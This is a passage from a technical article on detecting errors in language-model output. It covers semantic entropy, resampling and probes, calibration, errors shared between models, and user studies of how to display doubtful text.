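On the same text, comparing samples by meaning worked better than using GPT-3's own token probabilities. The word counts did about as well as the probabilities without needing access to them. The experiment also supports the objection to using another model's probabilities. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences with the average log probability from a LLaMA model, the result for wrong sentences was 0.754, barely better than random.

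They also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of each subject's real Wikipedia article. With the language-model judge, this hardly changed the score for wrong sentences (0.936) and raised the score for accurate ones to 0.731. So the model's other answers were nearly as useful as a short reference text for finding errors in these passages, where errors were very common.

This approach reuses the same 20 samples for every sentence, but it works poorly for details that a writer could reasonably leave out. The judge answers "no" both when a sample contradicts a sentence and when it doesn't mention the subject. A correct but minor fact, such as the title of someone's thesis, might appear in only two of the 20 samples and so look doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by generating questions directly about the detail. RELIC, an interface that lets users compare claims across samples,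 applies the same idea.

### Comparing samples of code

An entailment model is poor at detecting whether two programs are equivalent. Two functions can return the same result for every input even if one uses a loop and the other a built-in command, while changing a single character can alter what a program does.

If the samples are complete enough to run, a program can instead group them by behaviour, running each one on the same inputs and putting those with identical outputs in one group. It then computes the entropy from the group sizes, as it would for text. This requires test inputs but not the correct outputs, because it measures only whether the samples agree.

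Suppose a user asks for a Python function that rounds a positive number to the nearest whole number, and the model writes ten versions. All ten turn 2.3 into 2 and 2.7 into 3. For 2.5, seven return 3, but three return 2 because they use Python's built-in "round", which rounds ties to the even number. The groups of 7 and 3 give an entropy of 0.61 and show that the user didn't specify how to round ties. If the inputs hadn't included a tie, all ten functions would have fallen into one group with an entropy of 0. Grouping by behaviour therefore detects only the differences that the chosen inputs expose. It also requires a safe place to run untested code, and it doesn't work for fragments that don't run.

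The resulting score covers the whole program, so a user still has to find the doubtful line. *R-U-SURE?* (2023), by Johnson and colleagues, describes a method that locates it. The method samples several continuations of the user's code and treats each as something the user might have intended. It estimates how useful a suggestion would be from the edits needed to turn it into each of these versions. It then marks regions of the suggestion as "UNSURE" where doing so raises the estimated usefulness across the versions.

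If a user begins a script to plot a budget, every sample might open the same database but request different columns. The line that opens the database can stay unmarked, while a mark on the column request shows the user where to look. In one of the paper's examples, adding marks improved the estimate for every sampled intention except the one that had supplied the suggestion, which needed no correction. Because the method works with edits to the code, it may also mark harmless differences between samples, such as another way of writing the same test.

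### How many samples are enough

An answer with probability p fails to appear in n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how often this happens.

| Probability of the alternative | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

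Five samples will more often than not miss an answer that has a 10% probability, and ten samples will still miss it about a third of the time. A program would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Missing it does no harm if the common answer is correct. But if the common answer is wrong and the 10% answer is correct, all five samples will repeat the same error 59% of the time, and the user will see unanimous agreement.

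Missing some of the possible answers also tends to make the entropy estimate too low. For two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33, but an estimate from counting the answers in five samples averages 0.22. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on real questions, using 100 samples per question as the reference. The number of groups was off by 4.2 on average with five samples and by 3.7 with ten.

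A signal whose estimates are too low can still rank answers well if it underestimates right and wrong answers similarly. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples ranked whole passages almost as well as 20, with correlations with human ratings of 0.76 and 0.78 respectively. A higher sampling temperature produces more varied answers but also more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found the method not very sensitive to such settings.

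If a program samples ten answers in addition to the one it displays, the model has to generate eleven answers instead of one. The program can request them at the same time, so the waiting time need not grow as much as the bill. Comparing the answers takes little compute with a small entailment model. But Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare short answers, which can take up to 90 additional requests if all ten answers differ.

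### Getting by with fewer samples

With two samples, the count-based version can give only two scores, one for agreement and one for disagreement. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, get more from each sample by combining the counts with the answers' probabilities. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so the program can conclude that the entropy is low without sampling again. Their Bayesian method starts with an assumption about how many meanings the answers to a question usually have, which it learns from 200 other questions, and updates its estimate of the entropy after every sample. It can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more samples for difficult questions.

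Ciosek and colleagues report that the method matches the AUROC of the earlier estimates with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten. The table shows their results for a fixed number of samples, averaged over four question sets. It includes the log probability of a single answer, which requires no resampling.

| Model | Log probability of one answer | Counts, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Counts, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples |
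|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

With two samples, the Bayesian method gained 0.06 to 0.08 over counting on average, but with five it gained only 0.01 to 0.02. For Mistral Small, the largest of the three models, counting two samples was no better than reading the log probability of one answer. With two samples from Mistral Small, the Bayesian method did worse than the log probability on one of the four question sets and worse than P(True) on another. The method requires token probabilities, so it cannot be used with models that return only text.

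Pan and colleagues address that situation by estimating how many meanings the samples have missed. They start from a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If many of the observed meanings appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The simplest version estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings by dividing the number of meanings seen once by the number of samples. For five answers in groups of 3, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/5. They use a more cautious formula and combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly the sampled answers entail one another.

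At five samples, this correction reduced the average error in the estimated number of meanings from 4.2 to 2.9. It also raised the average AUROC to 0.694, from 0.671 for entropy calculated directly from the observed groups. At eight samples, the correction scored 0.709 and the plain entropy scored 0.703. At ten, the plain entropy was better, scoring 0.705 against 0.694 for the correction. The correction's AUROC fell by 0.015 when it had two more samples, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. Better estimates of the number of meanings did not reliably identify more errors.

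Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, need no repeated sampling once trained. Wang (2025) describes the method in *SEReDeEP*. Developers first compute the semantic entropy of many training questions by sampling, then label each question's entropy "high" or "low". They train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict this label from the model's internal state during a single answer. They don't need to know which answers are correct. For a new question, the probe's probability of "high" is the doubt score.

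According to Wang, probes reduce the computation by two orders of magnitude and keep over 90% of the accuracy. Generating one answer instead of ten saves only about tenfold, so the rest would have to come from the comparisons or from a different way of counting. *ShED-HD* (Vathul, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes probes on internal states as often less effective than resampling. Its method also uses a single answer, but feeds the sequence of token entropies into a small neural network. The paper reports that this method did better than the probes on types of question that were not in the training data. In practice, probes require an open-weight model.

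### Where grouping goes wrong

Grouping can make a difference in detail look like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. All three agreed with the reference answer, but the program put the year and the full date in separate groups because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. Calculated from the counts, the entropy is 0.64, the same as if the two groups had been conflicting years.

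For biographies, the researchers used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it can also group answers that conflict. If the samples come in the order "1998", "1 October 1998", "5 May 1998", and the program compares each new answer only with the first member of the group, all three end up together and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes last, the two full dates form separate groups. The program would have to compare every pair to detect the conflict, and it would still need a rule for where to put "1998".

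Open questions cause a different problem, because several answers can be right. If someone asks a model to name a French river, ten samples might give the Loire four times, the Seine three times, the Rhône twice and the Garonne once. The entropy is 1.28, higher than the 0.90 for the disputed bridge, although every answer is correct. Ambiguous questions have the same effect when the samples reflect different interpretations. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate this variation from variation due to missing knowledge. Their test questions mostly have one accepted answer, so the AUROC of 0.790 is weak evidence of how well the method would work on requests for examples, advice or ideas.

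A program could instead count only contradictions. "The Loire is a French river" and "The Seine is a French river" can both be true, so they would no longer raise a false alarm. But the program would also miss inventions when a model made up a different river each time, because those answers wouldn't contradict each other either.

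## Checking that the signal tracks errors

A developer can test a doubt signal before any user sees it, using a sample of outputs labelled right or wrong. The sample should come from the same model, settings and kind of requests as the finished tool. The labellers should not see the signal, because a high doubt score could sway their verdict on a borderline claim. The developer then computes the AUROC, compares confidence with accuracy if users will see a number, and counts hits and false flags at the threshold the tool will use. If the developer used labelled outputs to choose that threshold, the count needs a fresh sample, because a threshold tends to perform best on the data used to choose it.

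An AUROC below 0.5 means that the signal tends to flag correct answers more strongly than wrong ones. In Cherif's test of small models, semantic entropy scored below 0.5, as did two of the other five detectors, including a language model acting as judge.

A good overall AUROC can also mislead if the sample mixes easy and hard subjects. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 legal questions wrong but only 5 of 100 geography questions, and a signal gives every legal answer the same high score and every geography answer the same low one. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.81, although it does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject. The developer should also compute the AUROC within each subject.

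Results from one kind of question often don't carry over to another. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) scored answers by the average log probability of their tokens. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.68 on mathematics and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.77, 0.64 and 0.59.

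Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the tool can display 70% instead. But this correction keeps the answers' ranking by confidence the same, so the AUROC does not change.

### Fifty errors in a thousand claims

Suppose a model writes 1,000 factual claims, 50 of which are wrong, and a signal flags 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 30 wrong claims and 95 correct ones, so 24% of the 125 flagged claims are wrong. A user who checks every flagged claim looks up about four claims for each error found, compared with 20 when checking claims at random. Of the 875 unflagged claims, 20 are wrong, which is an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 5% for all the claims.

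The same signal gives very different results when errors are more or less common.

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Flags | Real errors among the flags | Share of flags that are errors | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 250 | 180 | 72% | 120 |
| 50 | 125 | 30 | 24% | 20 |
| 10 | 105 | 6 | 6% | 4 |

As a model improves, most of the flags its users see become false alarms, even if the signal stays equally good. This also limits what a developer can learn from tests on text full of errors. In the GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues used, 73% of the sentences were wrong, and 94% of this signal's flags would have been correct.

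The signal in the example is also better than most of those tested so far. If the doubt scores of right and wrong claims follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of the errors while flagging 10% of the correct claims corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86. A signal with an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, would catch 22 of the 50 errors at the same rate of false flags. A signal with an AUROC of 0.66, which claim-conditioned probability reached for two of the English-writing models, would catch 12.

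When errors are rare, checking the signal requires labeling many claims. At an error rate of 5%, someone has to label about 1,000 claims to find 50 errors. If the signal catches 30 of those 50, its estimated hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from 46% to 72%. A sample of 100 claims would contain only about five errors, too few for a useful estimate.

### Errors the model does not doubt

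Some missed errors fall just below the threshold, and lowering it would catch them. Stable errors are harder to catch because they look like learned facts on any measure of the model's uncertainty. If 15 of the 50 errors in the example are stable, the signal can catch at most 35, unless the tool also flags claims that show no uncertainty, most of which are correct.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly the usual detectors do on such errors. For each question a model answered wrongly at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise. They tested each detector twice, once with only self-consistent errors among the wrong answers and once with only inconsistent ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open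 models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the model and on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

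Semantic entropy fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, which makes its entropy close to zero. Correct answers sometimes vary, so they can have higher entropy than these errors, and the AUROC drops below 0.5. Token probability did little better than chance, even though it was not part of the definition.

The probes did better because they are classifiers trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and they use the model's internal state rather than its uncertainty. That state apparently differs between self-consistent errors and known facts. The probes were less useful on unfamiliar material, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 for self-consistent errors when trained on one question set and tested on the other.

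A model can also assign high certainty to a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after an unrelated introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 10% to 40% of the resulting errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These high-certainty errors also tended to recur across different introductions. For Llama on trivia questions, two introductions shared 27% of their high-certainty errors, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

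The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), put the range at 9% to 43%. Both studies leave out questions to which the model never knew the answer, and the researchers chose introductions that produced errors, so neither study's figures give the share of confident errors among all of a model's errors. They do show that high certainty is common even among errors that a plainer prompt would have avoided.

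### Errors that rewording corrects

A possible remedy for this last kind of error is to reword the question instead of repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses rewording to sort wrong answers into three groups. A wrong answer is a *semantic illusion* if the model answers correctly under at least one equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting. The name comes from experiments in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no variant produces the right answer but at least one leads the model to express doubt, the error is *expressed uncertainty*. If the model stays wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a *confabulation*.

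Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that change from sample to sample, which is almost the opposite of the new sense. Even in the new sense, a confabulation is not always a stable error, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time. A semantic illusion can be stable as long as the user repeats the same wording.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A user who asks once will see an admission of doubt less often than that, because an error counted as expressed uncertainty if the model admitted doubt in any one of the variants.

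Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions under the plain instructions. When the model was invited to admit doubt, they missed 50% of the few confabulations that remained. This increase is uncertain because the miss rates behind the 50% average varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Signals from the model's internal state worked best for confabulations, consistent with Tan and colleagues' results for probes.

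Rewording is therefore a useful addition to resampling, but one rewording will rarely be enough. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of paraphrases got the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. At 13%, five paraphrases have about an even chance of producing the right answer at least once. The classification became fairly stable at around ten paraphrases.

### Whether better models make more of these errors

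The most direct evidence on the effect of model size comes from Tan and colleagues, who counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors fell markedly while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Simhi and colleagues found something similar in a narrower comparison, where Gemma 2 27B's certainty in its errors was as high as the 9B version's, and sometimes slightly higher.

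A growing share of self-consistent errors lowers the AUROC even when the signal works as well as before on each kind of error, because the overall AUROC is the average for the two kinds, weighted by their shares. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. If 30% of the errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is 0.76, and if half are, it is 0.67. The larger model still makes fewer errors in total, so its users may be better off, but a doubt signal will help them less with the errors that remain.

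These studies cover open models from 2024 answering short factual questions, and none includes the leading commercial models of 2026. Those models usually reason before they answer, which may change the results. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 pairings of model and question set, but it usually worsened the calibration of token probability, in one case raising the calibration error from 0.047 to 0.200. This fits the earlier point that a final answer can have a probability near 1 once the reasoning has reached it.

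The result favours resampling over token probabilities for models that reason, but it does not show that resampling now catches stable errors. If the samples always agree, calibration improves as the model becomes more accurate, but users still cannot tell from the agreement which answers are wrong.

### What post-training does to the signal

Developers first train a *base* model to predict text. They then post-train it to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate good answers and then rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a test. The first stage rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) concludes from this that a base model's confidence should be calibrated over the meanings of its answers as well as over tokens, provided the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed. The theory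 gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, but doesn't rule it out.

The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before post-training and less well afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result and adds a likely reason why later models still have the problem. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

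Newer measurements mostly agree. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that instruction tuning worsened calibration in most of five model families, with Mistral's models as the notable exception. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for every question. Rescaling cannot fix this, because right and wrong answers get almost the same scores. Simhi and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in Mistral 7B. About 20% of the errors they collected from the base version had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of those from the tuned version had a probability above 0.9.

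Part of the effect may come from the chat format rather than the training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate the two causes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026, cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion*) found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A developer who asks a model to rate an answer could therefore test whether presenting it as the user's gives a better signal.

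Post-training can also reduce the variety of answers on which resampling depends. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers per question and counted how often all ten fell into one group. This happened on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the tuned version. The rate was much lower for other tuned models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for a version of Tulu 3. It evidently depends heavily on the training recipe. In one model that Liu tested at successive stages of training, the rate was 0% for the base version, 1.5% after it had learned to imitate example answers and 4.0% after preference training.

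When all ten answers form one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. Token entropy was still somewhat informative on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.60. In a larger test on TruthfulQA, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of single-group questions only from 40% to 38%.

A model that can answer a question correctly should give the same answer each time, so a single group is not a fault in itself. The rates also depend on how the program groups the answers. Liu's main method, which compares word pairs, gives a rate of 40% for TruthfulQA, while a method that compares numerical representations of meaning gives 79%. Liu's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the exact figures need replication. Still, developers have good reason to repeat the check when they move a tool to another model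 or to a new version of the same model.

### When the source is wrong

Many assistants now answer from documents that a user uploads or a search engine finds. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens to token uncertainty when such a document is false. They took questions with supporting passages and had a version of GPT-4.1 write misleading passages for some of them. They then sampled 15 answers from each model with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one.

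With the misleading passage, models often gave wrong answers in nearly all 15 samples. The researchers then looked at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the passage. In all three models, uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell, even though the passage contradicted what the model had learned. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B was given a passage in which a fictional Oliver Trump had won the 2024 American election. It named him as president and gave that answer more support than it had given its own answer without the passage.

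The measure used for this comparison averages over the most confident tokens in each answer, so it could miss low confidence in one decisive word. The result is still expected, because token probabilities depend on the preceding text, which here includes the false passage, and an answer copied from that passage can have a very high probability. Resampling with the same passage has the same weakness, because every sample is generated from the false statement. The labelled sample for a tool that reads documents should therefore include outdated and mistaken documents. A developer can also compare the answer with one generated without the document.

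### Asking a different model

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled, a different model might still answer differently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5 14B had a stable error. They therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's internal state. For science answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on that model alone detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, raised this to 0.845, and adding one on Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879.

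Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while 33% would be expected from picking wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

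Choosing a model from another company reduces shared errors only a little. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on errors 2 percentage points more often than pairs from different companies, after accounting for accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5 points. Better models therefore tend to share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

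The 9.6% and the 60% are compatible partly because the 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong. If a second model is wrong on 40% of the first one's errors and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it repeats 24% of the errors. Free-text questions also allow far more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, and the 9.6% includes only errors that the second model repeated consistently.

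In a test from October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the agreement, because a single failing model counts as 100% agreement. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini alone. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, though the vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest.

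Disagreement between models can signal an error even when the majority is wrong. The same results allow a rough test of this. Gemini got 29 questions wrong, and on 24 of them at least one other model chose the right answer. A tool that flagged every question on which the models were split between right and wrong answers would therefore catch those 24 errors. It would also flag 181 of Gemini's 276 correct answers, so only 12% of its flags would mark real errors. Most of the false flags come from models weaker than Gemini. A developer could reduce them by comparing Gemini with only one or two strong models, but strong models are also the most likely to make the same mistakes as Gemini.

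In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, suppose a good second model checks the 875 unflagged claims. If it wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones and misses half of the 20 remaining errors because it shares them, it adds 53 flags, of which 10 (19%) are real errors. If it shares only a tenth of the errors, it adds 61 flags, of which 18 (30%) are real errors. Both rates are close to the original signal's 24%, and some of the errors the second model finds would be stable ones that the original signal could not have caught.

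Shared errors can also distort the labels used in the check, because developers often use a language model to label answers as correct or wrong. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the grader's own company. In a test of a doubt signal, such a grader would count confident shared errors as correct answers and make the signal look better than it is. A grader that compares each answer with a trusted reference relies much less on its own answers, but someone still has to supply the reference.

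## Designing the display

Once a signal has passed these checks, the designer has to decide how much text each mark covers, whether confident text gets a mark too, what the marks look like, who sets the threshold and what the reader can do about a mark. In many studies of these choices, participants reported how much they trusted a display, how easy it made checking and which version they preferred. These ratings matter because people may switch off a display they dislike, but a display can get good ratings without helping anyone catch more errors.

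### From GLTR to five colours

Colouring words by their probability predates ChatGPT. GLTR, a tool that Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush released in 2019, helps people recognise machine-written text. It runs a finished text through a language model and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. The ten most probable words are green, the rest of the top hundred yellow, the rest of the top thousand red, and all others purple. Machine-written text tends to be mostly green, because programs usually pick probable words. A lot of green in GLTR therefore suggests that a machine wrote the text, whereas green in a display of possible errors means that the model was confident.

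OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, offered a similar view of newly generated text. It coloured each token by its probability and listed the most probable alternatives. Probability is more informative than rank here. In the bridge example, 1937 ranks second, so GLTR would colour it green whether its probability was 0.45 or 0.01.

The auditing tool from Lucas and colleagues gives this view to people who don't program, such as compliance officers. It shades tokens in five tiers, from dark green for probabilities of at least 0.8, through light green, yellow and orange, to red for those below 0.2. Hovering over a token shows its exact log probability and the main alternatives. Lucas and colleagues illustrate the display with an invented case in which an engineer finds that a made-up phrase in a legal summary consists of low-probability tokens. In real text, the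 tiers will often match errors less closely, since a harmless synonym can be orange and an error the model makes consistently can be dark green.

### How much text one mark covers

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people highlight whatever seemed uncertain to them in long answers from a language model. The readers highlighted single dates, whole sentences and, on unfamiliar topics, entire passages. Some doubted the relation between two statements. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Marks on single words would not show that conflict, because each year may be quite probable where it appears.

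In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) compared marks on words with marks on phrases in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate errors and a source text that the researchers told them to treat as true. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions. The marks ranged from red to green to show factuality scores, which measure how well each part of an answer agrees with a source. In the table of their results, trust and ease of checking are rated from 1 to 7, where 7 is best. Arrows mark ease ratings that differed significantly from those for the plain answer. The last column gives the average rank among all seven versions, where 1 is best.

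| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease, first | Ease, second | Rank, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 ↑ | 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Phrases, only low scores coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases, underlined with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Words, all coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 ↑ | 4.23 ↓ | 3.94 |
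| Words, only low scores coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 ↑ | 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Words, underlined with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 ↓ | 5.16 |

Participants preferred marks on phrases to marks on words. In the first experiment, 53% chose phrases and 27% chose words, and in the second, every phrase design had a better average rank than every word design. Word marks scored well on ease in the first experiment but badly in the second. Do and colleagues suggest that the number of marks explains the change, since the first answer had 10 marked terms and the later ones had 17 and 39. They recommend marking larger units in longer answers. Phrase marks are less precise, though, because one wrong word lowers the score of its whole phrase and the reader has to find the word. Do and colleagues did not test a single score for the whole answer, which programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues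 had found unhelpful for locating errors.

The benefit for checking is less certain than the preference. Colouring every phrase made checking feel easier in the first experiment, but in the second, participants rated no design significantly easier to check than the plain answer. They had also read the answer and its source before rating any marks, which could have made the marked versions seem easier to check.

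Trust rose with almost every design, although about half of the first answer was wrong and the marks didn't change its wording. Do and colleagues see signs of better-calibrated trust, because the few participants who had first thought the answer accurate (17 in one experiment, 13 in the other) trusted the system less after seeing the marks, while the others trusted it more. Some of this movement towards the middle would occur by chance, because the groups were based on people's first ratings.

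The factuality scores are also a different signal from token probability. In the first experiment the researchers wrote the scores by hand, and in the second a program measured how similar each part was to a correct version of the answer. Both methods required knowing the truth, whereas token probability depends only on the model's predictions. With a good source to check against, a factuality scale would show a stable error in red, while a probability scale would show it in dark green. The ratings therefore show how much people like these displays when the signal is much better than any a model can supply about itself.

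### Marking confident text too

Participants in the second experiment significantly preferred colours on every phrase to colours on only the doubtful ones. This preference makes sense for a factuality score, because green means that the source supports the phrase. But if the colours were based on token probability, colouring all unflagged text green would present every error the signal misses as correct.

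Leaving high-confidence text unmarked avoids that endorsement, but readers may still take the lack of a mark as approval. Mei and colleagues later tested a tool that highlights doubtful passages, and 6 of the 18 participants worried that it fragmented their reading or drew their attention away from the rest of the text. One said there was "no way" they would have checked a sentence that the tool hadn't marked. A display that marks only doubtful parts should therefore show figures from the developer's own tests on how many errors it tends to miss.

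### Hiding doubtful text

A designer could also remove the doubtful text. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Each participant read four biographies in one of five designs. If the part about Paris was wrong in the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", participants might see the sentence unchanged, with the wrong part in orange, or with the right part in blue. The other two designs changed it to "He studied architecture [..]" or "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s". A language model wrote the vague version by making each wrong fact less precise and merging it with the correct ones, and the researchers then corrected the result by hand.

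After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. They could open the Wikipedia article to check. The table gives the averages from Do and Geyer, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Design | Trust | Statements judged correctly | Opened the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct facts in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
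| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Participants trusted both hiding designs more than the other three. Both also led to better judgements than the orange highlights, but their advantage over the plain answer was not significant. Participants didn't rate the shortened answers as significantly less complete or coherent.

These results depend on perfect knowledge of the errors, since human annotators had already decided which facts were wrong and the hiding designs removed all of them. A real signal would do much worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a tool that hid every flagged claim would delete about three correct claims for each error it removed, and leave 20 errors in place. Readers could not recover or check a deleted claim. A vague version can also still be wrong, for instance if the move took place in 1948. The test may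 also have favoured hiding, since a participant could reject a false statement simply because the answer didn't contain it.

The result for orange highlights is more worrying because participants didn't treat them as a reliable guide to what was wrong. The highlights marked all the false statements and no others, so a participant who rejected every orange statement and accepted the rest would have scored 100%. Participants in this group scored 66%, the lowest of the five groups, although only the differences from the hiding designs were significant. They also opened the article less often, which may be chance.

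### Colours, numbers or words

Exact numbers next to the text were the least convenient design in the experiments by Do and colleagues. In the first experiment, the two colour designs averaged 4.73 and 4.71 for ease, compared with 4.35 for numbers. In the second, numbers on single words were the only design that participants ranked as low as the plain answer, and one participant complained that the coloured bubbles made the text hard to read. Showing the number only on hover, as Lucas and colleagues do, keeps the text readable. The number still needs a label, because readers could easily mistake it for the chance that the statement is true.

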